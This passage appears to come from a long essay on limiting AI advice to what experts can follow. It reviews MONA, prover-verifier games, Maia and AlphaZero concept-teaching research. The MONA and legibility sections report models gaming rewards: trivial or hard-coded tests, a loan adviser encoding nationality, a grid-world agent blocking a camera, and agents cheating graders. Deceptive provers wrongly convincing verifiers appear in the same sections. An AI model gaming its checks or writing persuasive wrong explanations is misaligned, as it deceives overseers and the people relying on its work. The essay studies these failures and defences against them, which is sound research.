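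The map came without an explanation of why it works. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen tried to supply one in *Jacobian Conjecture*, but they explained only which terms appear in the formulas, not their coefficients. Tao's post, dated one day after the announcement, goes much further. It starts with the fact that a typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, $L_1 L_2 L_3$. This product can be split into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways: $L_1$ and $L_2L_3$, $L_2$ and $L_1L_3$, or $L_3$ and $L_1L_2$. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one is therefore a map that sends three different inputs to the same output. Tao then restricts this map until it acts on ordinary three-dimensional space and can still be undone near every point. He has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for one step and verifies it by calculation.

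The counterexample would fail a rule that experts must be able to reproduce advice unaided, because mathematicians had missed it for 87 years. But it passed verification immediately, and experts could largely reconstruct it within a day.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether $n$ variables can be set to true or false so that a list of conditions holds, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every setting takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, was that every method takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ greater than zero. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that refutes it. Apart from a much smaller factor, the algorithm takes

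$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps. As $n$ grows, $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks toward zero, so the exponent eventually drops below $cn$ however small $c$ is.

Checking this result takes more than substituting three points into a formula. OpenAI provided a machine-checked proof in Lean for a slightly weaker bound, and experts quickly began rewriting the argument. Two days later, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted proofs that aimed for simplicity rather than the fastest algorithm. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an 18-page proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted about a month after the announcement. The proof requires no outside results. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore ideas,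 but they write that the main ideas are their own.

These quick follow-ups show that the refutation passes guided reconstruction, at least for leading specialists. The experts might not have been able to refute the hypothesis unaided, because by then they knew it was false and could see where to look from a working algorithm.

If the strict rule had withheld the refutation, an engineer who has to solve 3-SAT puzzles would have lost nothing. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the fastest version of the published algorithm does nothing cleverer than try every setting unless the puzzle has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. A theorist would have lost a great deal, because many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis. Those results may still be true, as Fortnow notes, but researchers need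 new arguments for them.

Not every AI proof is as easy to rebuild. The Riemann proof is still only partly understood, and smaller results have frustrated experts too. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that an OpenAI paper spends pages on routine setup and then introduces its key step deep in the text as if it were obvious. In *Even more on AI and math*, a mathematician found an AI proof that settled one of their own open problems very hard to follow, because the AI kept pushing through complications where most people would have looked for a simpler way. The mathematician was still glad to know the answer, and checking that the proof was correct would have been enough to provide it.

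### The cases side by side

| Case | Unaided reproduction | Guided reconstruction | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Fails by a wide margin, on AlphaGo's estimate | Partly, by studying how the game continued | Only roughly, by playing on or asking another strong program |
| Correct diagnoses of hard cases | Some pass, but the published averages don't reveal how many | Probably passes for most, since doctors had solved the original cases | Often possible, but sometimes only after more tests |
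| Physics calculations | Mostly passes if the expert has a day | Passes, by redoing the calculation | Passes, where the answer is easy to verify |
| Jacobian counterexample | Fails | Mostly passes, within a day | Passes in minutes |
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Fails | Passes for specialists, within days | Passes, with a proof checker |

The strict rule clearly excludes three of the five examples, but this fraction is a poor guide to everyday advice because Move 37 and the two mathematical results became famous for surprising experts. Nobody picked the physics problems for that reason, and the rule excludes little there. For an adviser that mostly handles routine work, the rule would probably exclude little advice, mostly a few discoveries that could each be worth more than thousands of ordinary recommendations.

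Either of the looser readings would allow the two mathematical results. Replacing the strict rule with checking would recover less of the excluded advice in medicine, where there is often no good test until after the treatment.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

An expert who learns the idea behind a surprising recommendation may later be able to make similar ones alone. Such recommendations would then pass even the strict rule. Schut and colleagues tested whether experts can learn this way at the highest level of chess.

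Schut and colleagues searched the self-taught program AlphaZero for concepts that humans lack. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already found many human concepts in it, although it had never seen a human game.

AlphaZero represents a chess position internally as lists of numbers, with 16,384 numbers at each of the two layers the researchers searched. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of these numbers, so a position can contain more or less of it. They then looked for concepts in three steps.

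1. *Extraction.* AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared the line it preferred with worse lines that it had rejected. Let $z_t^+$ be the internal numbers after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ those after $t$ moves of a rejected one. They searched for a vector $v$ that solves

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \geq v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t.$$

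The condition requires the preferred line to contain at least as much of the concept at every step. Minimizing $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, keeps the concept simple by keeping most entries at zero. To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

2. *Teachability.* For each concept they collected positions that illustrate it, and took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should help the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

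3. *Novelty.* They checked whether they could build the concept more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of what was left.

About 17 out of a thousand candidates would survive both filters. The novelty filter compares a concept only with games that people have played, so a concept can pass even if a grandmaster could work it out if asked.

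Four grandmasters then took part. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former world champions or close to that level. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles alone, then studied them with AlphaZero's preferred continuations but no explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

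| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). (The fourth grandmaster's second score may be 7 of 16, which fits the percentages in both versions of the paper, but this hardly changes the total.) The first figure is a rare direct measurement of how often experts reproduce an AI's choice unaided. Even on positions chosen to show ideas missing from human games, these players found AlphaZero's move a quarter of the time. As with the diagnoses, we can't tell from the average which moves would pass a threshold of 0.1.

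One puzzle shows what a grandmaster could learn from AlphaZero. The grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further, so that Black pushes a pawn to chase it away, then retreats it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the defenses around Black's king, and in one continuation this lets White sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing the moves. They went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

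After the teaching, results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed the right move in a later puzzle on the same concept because they were concerned about material, while AlphaZero gave more weight to space. According to the preprint, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes during the final test and then played something else. An adviser that listed several options might therefore match experts' thinking more often than one that gave a single answer.

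Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If each change is a whole number of puzzles, the standard error should be at least 0.3, because the eight gains and two losses add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles. Even at 0.3, the average gain would be more than two and a half standard errors above zero, so it probably isn't just luck.

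The cause of the gain is less certain. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. They also acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, rather than teaching them particular concepts. A control group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions could have tested this. The researchers made that comparison with neural networks but not with people, and four grandmasters were too few to split into groups.

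The study is good evidence that the best players in the world can learn some of AlphaZero's unusual ideas, and the researchers call it a proof of concept. It can't show what share of superhuman advice experts could be taught to reproduce, because the researchers discarded nearly all the candidate ideas before a human saw any of them. It also doesn't show that an ordinary professional could learn as well from examples alone. The four players in the study were among the top 0.004% of ranked players, and Schut and colleagues suspect that other people may need different teaching methods.

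If the same approach worked in medicine, the strict rule would delay some good advice rather than exclude it forever. Suppose a system discovers that a cheap drug no doctor would think of prescribing prevents a complication. The rule would bar the system from recommending the drug at first, but researchers could test it, publish the result and teach it in medical schools. Once one doctor in ten would prescribe the drug unprompted, the system could recommend it to the rest. In the meantime, some patients would suffer a complication that the drug could have prevented, and their number would depend on how quickly the profession learns.

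## Training a model to stay within what an expert can follow

A developer could apply the strict rule as a filter that blocks any advice too few experts would have reached. But the model would still have learned to look for high-scoring advice whether or not anyone can follow it. Researchers have also tried to build the limit into training. Their methods range from copying experts to rewarding any step whose purpose an overseer can see. Much of the evidence comes from chess, because websites have recorded huge numbers of human moves and strong engines can evaluate each one.

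### Copying players of a given strength

Imitation is the most restrictive method. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, describe Maia, a chess program that predicts which move a person will play rather than which move is best. It uses the same kind of neural network as AlphaZero but learns from human games on the website Lichess. The researchers trained nine versions on 12 million games each, one for every band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900. (The average rating on Lichess is about 1525.)

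They then tested each version on about 500,000 positions per band, leaving out opening moves and moves made with little time left. The versions they list were best at predicting players near their own band, and got the exact move right 51–53% of the time. A perfect score is impossible because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. Leela, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero, matched human moves at most 46% of the time, and Stockfish, a more traditional engine, at most 41%.

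The Stockfish result suggests that using a less capable model won't necessarily satisfy the strict rule. Programmers usually weaken a chess engine by limiting how many moves ahead it looks. But every weakened version of Stockfish matched the moves of strong players better than those of weak ones, so weakening the engine didn't make it play like a weak human. A weaker medical model might likewise give advice that no doctor, good or bad, would give.

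Maia reproduces both good human moves and mistakes, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that it predicted even large blunders better than Leela did. When they added a small search of future positions, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

A program trained this way can't become much better than the people it copies, because training counts a better move as an error if the human didn't play it. It can become slightly better, because it always plays the move it predicts a human is most likely to play. Suppose 40% of players find the right move and the rest are spread across ten different mistakes. The program then plays the right move every time, but if 60% of players make the same mistake, it makes that mistake every time. Imitation removes the mistakes that vary from person to person and keeps the ones people share, so a model that imitated cardiologists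 in 1985 would have recommended flecainide.

Maia could also help a stronger engine follow the strict rule. It assigns a probability to every legal move, an estimate of $h(r)$, the chance that a player of that level would choose it. A developer could let a strong engine pick the best of the moves that Maia rates at 10% or more, or use Maia as the trusted source for a quantilizer. This would preserve some of the engine's judgment. However, the accuracy figures above cover only the most likely move, while the rule depends on whether people play the moves that Maia rates at 10% about a tenth of the time. Also, few professions could supply 12 million fully recorded decisions for each skill level.

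### Leaving positions that a weaker partner can handle

Imitation gives up most of what makes a strong system useful. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes programs that keep more of that usefulness. They may play any move, however unusual, but they do best if a much weaker partner can take over at any moment and still play well. The paper calls an action interpretable if a weaker agent can continue well from it.

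In a hospital, for example, a drug regimen that is the best available when a specialist adjusts the dose every few hours may be dangerous if a junior doctor has to manage it overnight. A skill-compatible adviser would recommend something simpler when the junior doctor is on duty.

Hamade and colleagues tested this in two forms of team chess. Each team had a strong program and a copy of Maia trained on games by players rated 1100, roughly the 20th percentile on Lichess.

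- In the *tag team* format, a coin flip before each move decides which partner plays it. The partners cannot consult.
- In *hand and brain*, which is popular with grandmasters, the strong program names a type of piece, such as a knight. Maia then chooses which knight to move and where.

They built three strong programs for these games. The *tree* program is Maia with the ability to look ahead, and it judges future positions by Maia's own expectations. The *attuned* program is Leela after further training on 10,000 games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia. The *expector* needs no training of its own but must have models of the other players. In the tag team format, it considers the four possible results $s$ of the next two coin flips, and picks the move $m$ that maximizes

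$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{s} P(\text{win} \mid m, s).$$

A brilliant move that requires an equally brilliant follow-up scores badly here, because half the time Maia has to find the follow-up. In hand and brain, the expector averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.

The table shows each program's score against Leela, counting a draw as half a win, so 50% means an even match. In the team games, Leela also had Maia as its partner.

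| Strong program | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess, without partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 55–56.5% | 14% |
| Attuned | 55% | 55–56% | 4.5–12.5% |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

(The ranges for hand and brain reflect small differences between figures in the paper. The attuned program's range in ordinary chess covers two versions, one for each team format.)

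All three programs lose heavily to Leela on their own but beat it when both sides have a weak partner. Being weaker than Leela doesn't explain this by itself, since Maia does badly in the strong role. In the tag team games, the expector played slightly worse than Leela so that its partner could play much better. The expector's moves gave away an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances, against 1.16 for Leela's, but its partner's moves gave away only 3.37 points, against 4.21 for Leela's partner.

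Part of this advantage comes from setting traps for the weak player on the other team rather than from helping a partner. Hamade and colleagues built one expector that only set traps, which scored 62.5%, and another that only helped its partner, which scored 57%. The second score is the better guide to professional advice, where there is usually no opponent to trick. In hand and brain, the tree program scored highest even though it led its partner to play slightly worse moves than Maia would have chosen alone.

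The results also depend on knowing the partner well. The expector built for 1100-rated partners dropped from 66.5% to 53% when paired with a Maia trained on 1900-rated players, and the tree program lost with 41.5%. Programs built for the stronger Maia still won with the weaker one, perhaps because they set fewer risky traps. The expector and the attuned program both scored only 44% with a weakened Stockfish, even though it played about as well as Maia. A developer building a skill-compatible medical adviser would therefore need to know how its doctors practice, as well as how good they are.

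An approximate model of the partner may be enough, though. In a further test, the partners were models of 23 individual Lichess players, and the expector used the generic Maia closest to each player's rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it was clearly ahead with 18 of the 23 partners. No human played in any of these games, so it is uncertain whether real players would benefit as much.

### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

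A program can safely learn from the results of chess games because the winner is indisputable. But measures of success in professional work are usually flawed, and a model that learns from them may engage in *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a Google DeepMind paper that addresses reward hacks that take several steps.

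In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program in situation $s_i$ learns to choose the action $a_i$ that maximizes the expected value of

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \gamma\, r(s_{i+1},a_{i+1}) + \gamma^2 r(s_{i+2},a_{i+2}) + \dots$$

Here $r$ is the reward for each step, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later rewards less weight. The program gets credit now for everything its action makes possible later. Under MONA, it maximizes only

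$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

The first term is the immediate reward for the current step. The second is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the step leads to, and later events don't change the step's reward.

Suppose a hospital rewards a program for how much patients improve on a symptom score. If the program records a new patient as sicker than she is, it loses 1 point for the inaccurate entry but earns 5 points later when she seems to recover. An honest entry loses no points and earns 2 later. With $\gamma = 1$, ordinary training favors the exaggeration by 4 points to 2. Under MONA, the later points don't count toward the first step, so the exaggeration earns $-1$ and the honest entry earns 0, plus any points for the overseer's approval. The honest entry scores higher because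 the overseer has no reason to think that overstating the patient's symptoms will help her.

Under MONA, a step that makes no sense to the overseer earns no extra reward, whether it is a trick or a brilliant idea. The overseer therefore doesn't have to notice the trick, whereas most defenses against reward hacking require somebody to recognize bad behavior and penalize it, which becomes harder as systems become more capable. Farquhar and colleagues prove formally that MONA training gives a program no incentive to influence later situations or rewards when it chooses an action. The program still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, for example by making a useless step look valuable.

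A program trained this way could still have ideas that humans would not have had. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah point out in *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, that a program could think of a new strategy and explain to people why it would work. It could also carry out familiar steps faster and on a larger scale than any person.

### The test-writing experiment

The main experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on short programming problems. Programmers often write tests before code, with each test specifying what the code should return for a particular input. The model wrote ten tests for each problem and then wrote code to pass them.

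A separate copy of Gemini graded the tests. A test earned 1 point if its input was valid and its stated answer correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and nothing otherwise. The grade did not depend on whether the ten tests covered different kinds of input. For the code, the model earned the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus 0.002 points per character. The model could therefore make the coding step easier by writing trivial tests, and the reward for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the reward for the code.

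Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. Ordinary training and MONA had the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also reinforced the choice of tests. Because Gemini was already good at these problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both models were writing better code, but the ordinary model already tended to write narrower tests. By about 500 steps it was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, its only test was the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged, while the MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary model's code usually returned a fixed answer.

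The ordinary model earned more reward in training but did worse on high-quality tests it hadn't seen. A developer who looked only at the reward would have picked the wrong model. Both models tried the trick during training, so MONA didn't succeed merely because its model never came across the trick.

In one of the other two experiments, ordinary training produced a loan adviser that encoded applicants' nationality in the tone of its summaries. In the other, it produced a program that blocked a camera in a simple grid world so it could score twice. Training with MONA produced neither behavior.

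There seems to be little independent follow-up. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that in the camera experiment, the ordinary program hacked its reward 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time, compared with 0% and 99.9% with MONA. These numbers come from data the DeepMind team released, so they confirm the published result but are not a new replication.

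In the original experiment, the overseer had perfect foresight because the researchers computed its approval from an ideal solution. Heath also tested a more realistic overseer, made of simple classifiers trained on examples to recognize intended and hacked behavior. The best of the resulting programs never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and a program that usually fails has few chances to cheat. With longer training, it might have learned either to do the task as intended or to hack.

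### What MONA gives up

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacks that need only one step. In the test-writing experiment, a model could write code that recognizes each test input and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues report that their model sometimes did this, although the penalty for long code outweighed the gain. They recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. One-step hacks are a serious problem for professional advice. If a program hands over a complete treatment plan at once, the whole plan is a single step, and the overseer has to find any trick in it by reading.

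The method also gives up good strategies that nobody can understand in advance. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for a MONA program to learn Move 37, because people could not foresee what the move was for. MONA can still do better than imitation. Suppose the approval for a step equals the reward that an expert could expect to earn by taking over afterwards. The program then maximizes the expected value of

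$$r(s_i,a_i) + V_{\text{expert}}(s_{i+1}),$$

where $V_{\text{expert}}$ is the total the expert would earn from the next situation onward. The expert's own action is always one of the options, so the program does at least as well as the expert by this measure. Farquhar and colleagues call this a one-step improvement on the expert, and imitation a "0-step" improvement.

MONA also doesn't guarantee good behavior over many steps. A harmful plan might look best to the overseer at every step. A model might also pursue a harmful plan that MONA doesn't reward, because of goals it picked up elsewhere in training.

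In 2025 the DeepMind team advised against using MONA to train the systems of the time, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer didn't trust the monitoring. They argued that those systems could do only limited harm and that developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They wanted to study the method before developers needed it for much more capable systems.

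Reward hacking has since become a common problem. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that AI agents often cheat on the automated tests that check their work, and sometimes reason explicitly about fooling the grader. This weakens the argument for waiting but doesn't refute it, since people did detect the cheating that MIRI describes. MONA also wouldn't prevent some of this cheating, because hard-coding the answers to tests, one of MIRI's examples, can take a single step.

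### How the methods match the three readings

Training a model to imitate experts approximates requiring that an expert could reproduce its advice unaided. If Maia's probabilities are right, its first choice is the move that players at the level it imitates are most likely to make, so that move passes the strict rule if any move does.

MONA can approximate different readings of the requirement, depending on how overseers decide what to approve. In the safest version that Farquhar and colleagues describe, overseers approve a step only if it would help them finish the task in their own way. This is close to unaided reproduction, except that the step itself may be new to them. In a looser version, which the researchers expect to be right more often, overseers judge whether a step will be useful if the program carries on. This is guided reconstruction if the overseers judge the reasons for the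 step and don't just trust the program. They can ask the program to explain the step first, but the explanation could also mislead them. MONA doesn't teach a model to explain its steps well, though prover-verifier games aim to.

An overseer could also try out a step and approve it if the result is good. This form of checking can bring back the reward hacks that MONA is meant to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with the loan adviser. They had a fixed model read each summary and make the loan decision, and used the result as the approval. The adviser learned to write more negatively about applicants of one nationality, and the fixed model rejected them even though the summaries didn't mention nationality.

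Skill-compatible chess comes closest to guided reconstruction, but it requires less, because the weaker partner has to continue well from a move without having to explain why it was good. The loan experiment shows how much this difference can matter. The fixed model used the summaries very effectively, as measured by the reward, so they would arguably count as interpretable under the definition Hamade and colleagues use. But anyone who read them as an honest account of the applicants' finances would have missed the real basis for the decisions.

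## Training a model to explain its answers to a less able reader

Since summaries like the loan adviser's can mislead people, researchers have also tried to train models to give explanations that a weaker reader can follow and check, a quality they call *legibility*. Their methods let a model find an answer however it can, then reward it for explaining the answer legibly. MONA discourages any step whose purpose an overseer can't foresee, whereas most of these methods allow a surprising step if the explanation makes it easy to check.

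Training for accuracy alone can make a model harder to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answers were right. People judging the solutions under time pressure became slower and less accurate. They struggled most with problems that the model often got wrong, where checking would have been most useful.

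### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy is a *prover-verifier game*, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021 and tried on toy problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, reads each problem and solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. In the main experiment, training the verifier took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the prover.

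The prover has two roles, and its instructions tell it which one to play. The *helpful* prover tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the *deceptive* prover tries to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Each round of training has two phases:

1. The researchers train the verifier to tell right from wrong solutions. It learns from solutions by the starting model and by the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct.
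2. They freeze the verifier and train the prover by reinforcement learning, picking its role at random. A solution earns more the further the verifier scores it above the prover's other attempts, provided that it is right in the helpful role or wrong in the deceptive one. A convincing solution that doesn't fit the role loses points, and so does any solution with a below-average score.

Both models then return to their starting state, and the next round begins with the new prover's solutions added to the verifier's training data.

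The deceptive role is necessary because a prover rewarded only for high scores from the verifier will learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes. When the researchers dropped the roles and trained the prover this way, its accuracy often collapsed. Several rounds of this training made the verifier harder to fool, but a small pilot found no significant improvement in how well people could judge the solutions.

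The game aims for two conditions. *Completeness* means that for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Real models only approximate these conditions, and so do people. The doctor in the earlier example who accepts 60% of wrong recommendations is far from meeting the soundness condition.

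The verifier became harder to fool. When the researchers trained new deceptive provers to attack it, the provers needed more and more training to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. The deceptive prover's mistakes also became subtler. An early solution to a problem about a lemonade stand rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the workings of fate. A later solution was for a problem in which two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs \$50. The prover added up the area correctly but gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25, and so concluded that the flatmates needed four gallons and owed \$100 each. The quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each flatmate owes \$75.

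The results depended on the difference in size between the prover and the verifier. With a verifier a tenth the size of the one in the main experiment, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive gibberish. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a deceptive prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. A developer training a medical adviser this way would have to carefully choose the verifier that stands in for the doctor.

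### Forty-five seconds per solution

To test whether solutions that suit a small model also suit people, Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 contractors and gave them 45 seconds to judge each solution. The contractors saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions and never learned whether they had judged correctly. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

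The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and they were correct much more often.

The evidence about deception is weaker and less reassuring. In a pilot, ten contractors caught fewer of the deceptive prover's mistakes as the rounds went on. They worked through the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result, and the researchers call the pilot potentially flawed. The result is still plausible because the verifier had trained against the deceptive prover and the contractors hadn't. A hospital that used this method might also have to train its doctors with examples of convincing but wrong advice.

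The problems were also easy enough for most adults to solve alone in a few minutes. The experiment therefore shows that training can save a hurried reader time, but not that people can judge an explanation of something they could never have worked out themselves.

The helpful prover, which was trained to be legible, was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Researchers call this loss the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model.

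Whether legibility is worth the lost accuracy depends on what happens to wrong answers. Suppose readers can't judge the answers of the model that is right 80% of the time, so they accept them all. Out of 100 answers, they act on 20 wrong ones. Suppose the legible model is right 60% of the time, and readers accept 95% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones. They then act on 57 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, and have to find another solution for the remaining 39 problems. A hospital might well prefer the legible model for choosing a dangerous drug, and the more accurate one for decisions a nurse can easily reverse.

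### A separate model for the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their experiment overstated how much accuracy a model loses by making its answers easy to follow, because the prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested letting one model work in whatever way gives the best answers and training another to explain those answers. This would also avoid training the first model on how its working notes read, which they feared could teach it to hide its intentions.

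Kim and Lee tried this in a *decoupled* game. They first trained a solver only for correct answers and froze it. A translator then received the problem and the solver's working, and rewrote the working so that a small verifier could check it. The translator also played a deceptive role, in which it learned the correct answer so that it could argue for a different one.

In its honest role, the translator writes four versions of each solution. A version loses 2 points if its final answer differs from the solver's, or if the verifier rates it no more convincing than the average of the four. If the solver was right, the other versions earn points according to how far their ratings are above the average. If the solver was wrong, they lose that many points instead.

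This last rule is supposed to discourage persuasive defenses of wrong answers, but Kim and Lee's scaling of the scores weakens it. None of four versions can score more than about 1.7 points above the average, so a very persuasive defense of a wrong answer loses at most that much, while a clumsy one loses 2. The translator is also penalized for correcting the solver, so protection against the solver's mistakes has to come from the verifier.

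In this game, "faithful" means only that the translator keeps the solver's answer. Its instructions also require it to keep the reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on this. A translator could replace a bad reason with a respectable one, much as the invented model cited a guideline for drug A.

Kim and Lee prove a theorem about an idealized version of the game, in which the verifier chooses its strategy first and the translator responds as well as it can. They show that the game is in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy, exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts every translation with a correct answer and rejects every solution with a wrong one. The proof assumes that the verifier can classify every solution correctly. Neither a small model nor a busy doctor can do that, so the theorem describes the goal of training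 but doesn't predict where it will end up. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tries to narrow this gap with a mathematical model in which the checker can make mistakes.

The experiments used models that are small by current standards. The solver and translator started from a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion. On 1,024 test problems in grade-school mathematics, the starting model got 9.6% right, the trained solver 57.0%, and the translator 56.9%. The translator's answer matched the solver's on all but about two problems (99.8%).

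Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. The difference should not all be attributed to a legibility tax, because their version used different models, training methods and instructions from the original. They also stopped it after four rounds because the deceptive prover could no longer catch up. They note that the prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have hurt its accuracy as much as the combined goals did.

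No people judged the translations. The experiment shows that a translator can preserve a solver's accuracy, but it doesn't measure how much more legible the translator makes the solver's working. Copying the working word for word would also have preserved the accuracy.

### One problem through solver, translator and verifier

Kim and Lee print the models' answers to one problem. Yesterday people borrowed 42 books from a library, and today they borrowed three times as many. How many did they borrow in total?

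Before training, the solver calculates $3 \times 42 = 126$ and stops there. After training, it adds yesterday's books and gets $42 + 126 = 168$, which is correct.

The untrained translator turns this into five steps. The first three only restate the question, and the last two contain the multiplication and the addition. After eight rounds of training, the translator uses only two steps. It states that people borrowed 42 books yesterday, calculates that they borrowed 126 today, and gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition.

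After the same training, the deceptive translator also writes that people borrowed 42 books yesterday and 126 today. It then gives 126 as the answer.

The verifier therefore has to choose between two texts with the same arithmetic and different last lines. To choose correctly, it has to interpret "in total" as covering both days and do the addition itself. A hurried person might prefer the wrong text, because its answer follows directly from the line above, while the correct text doesn't show the addition that gives 168.

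Kim and Lee see the shorter translation as an improvement on a wordy one. For guided reconstruction it is worse, because the reader has to supply the step that the deceptive version gets wrong. One sample can't show how common this is, but the cause could be general. The reward depends on what convinces the verifier, and a verifier that can do a sum itself doesn't need it written out, though a doctor might.

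### Teachers that start from the answer

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, separate solving from explaining even more completely. Their teacher model never solves anything. It receives a problem together with the correct solution, and writes an explanation that connects the two. A student model then reads the explanation, and the teacher's reward is roughly

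$$R = S - 3K.$$

Here $S$ measures how likely the student is to produce the correct solution after reading the explanation. $K$ measures how unnatural the explanation is to a student who knows only the question. It is the KL divergence between the teacher's predictions of each next word when it can see the solution and the student's predictions from the question and the explanation so far. Small extra terms penalize the single worst word, so that many easy steps can't offset one that would baffle the student.

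The researchers showed why $K$ is necessary by removing it. The teacher learned simply to repeat the solution in its explanation, which makes the solution easy for the student to produce but teaches it nothing. They then trained new students on each teacher's explanations and tested them on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The average scores were:

| Training | Average score |
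|---|---|
| None | 39.2% |
| Explanations from a teacher rewarded without $K$ | 34.1% |
| Edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model | 46.6% |
| Explanations from a teacher with the full reward | 49.5% |

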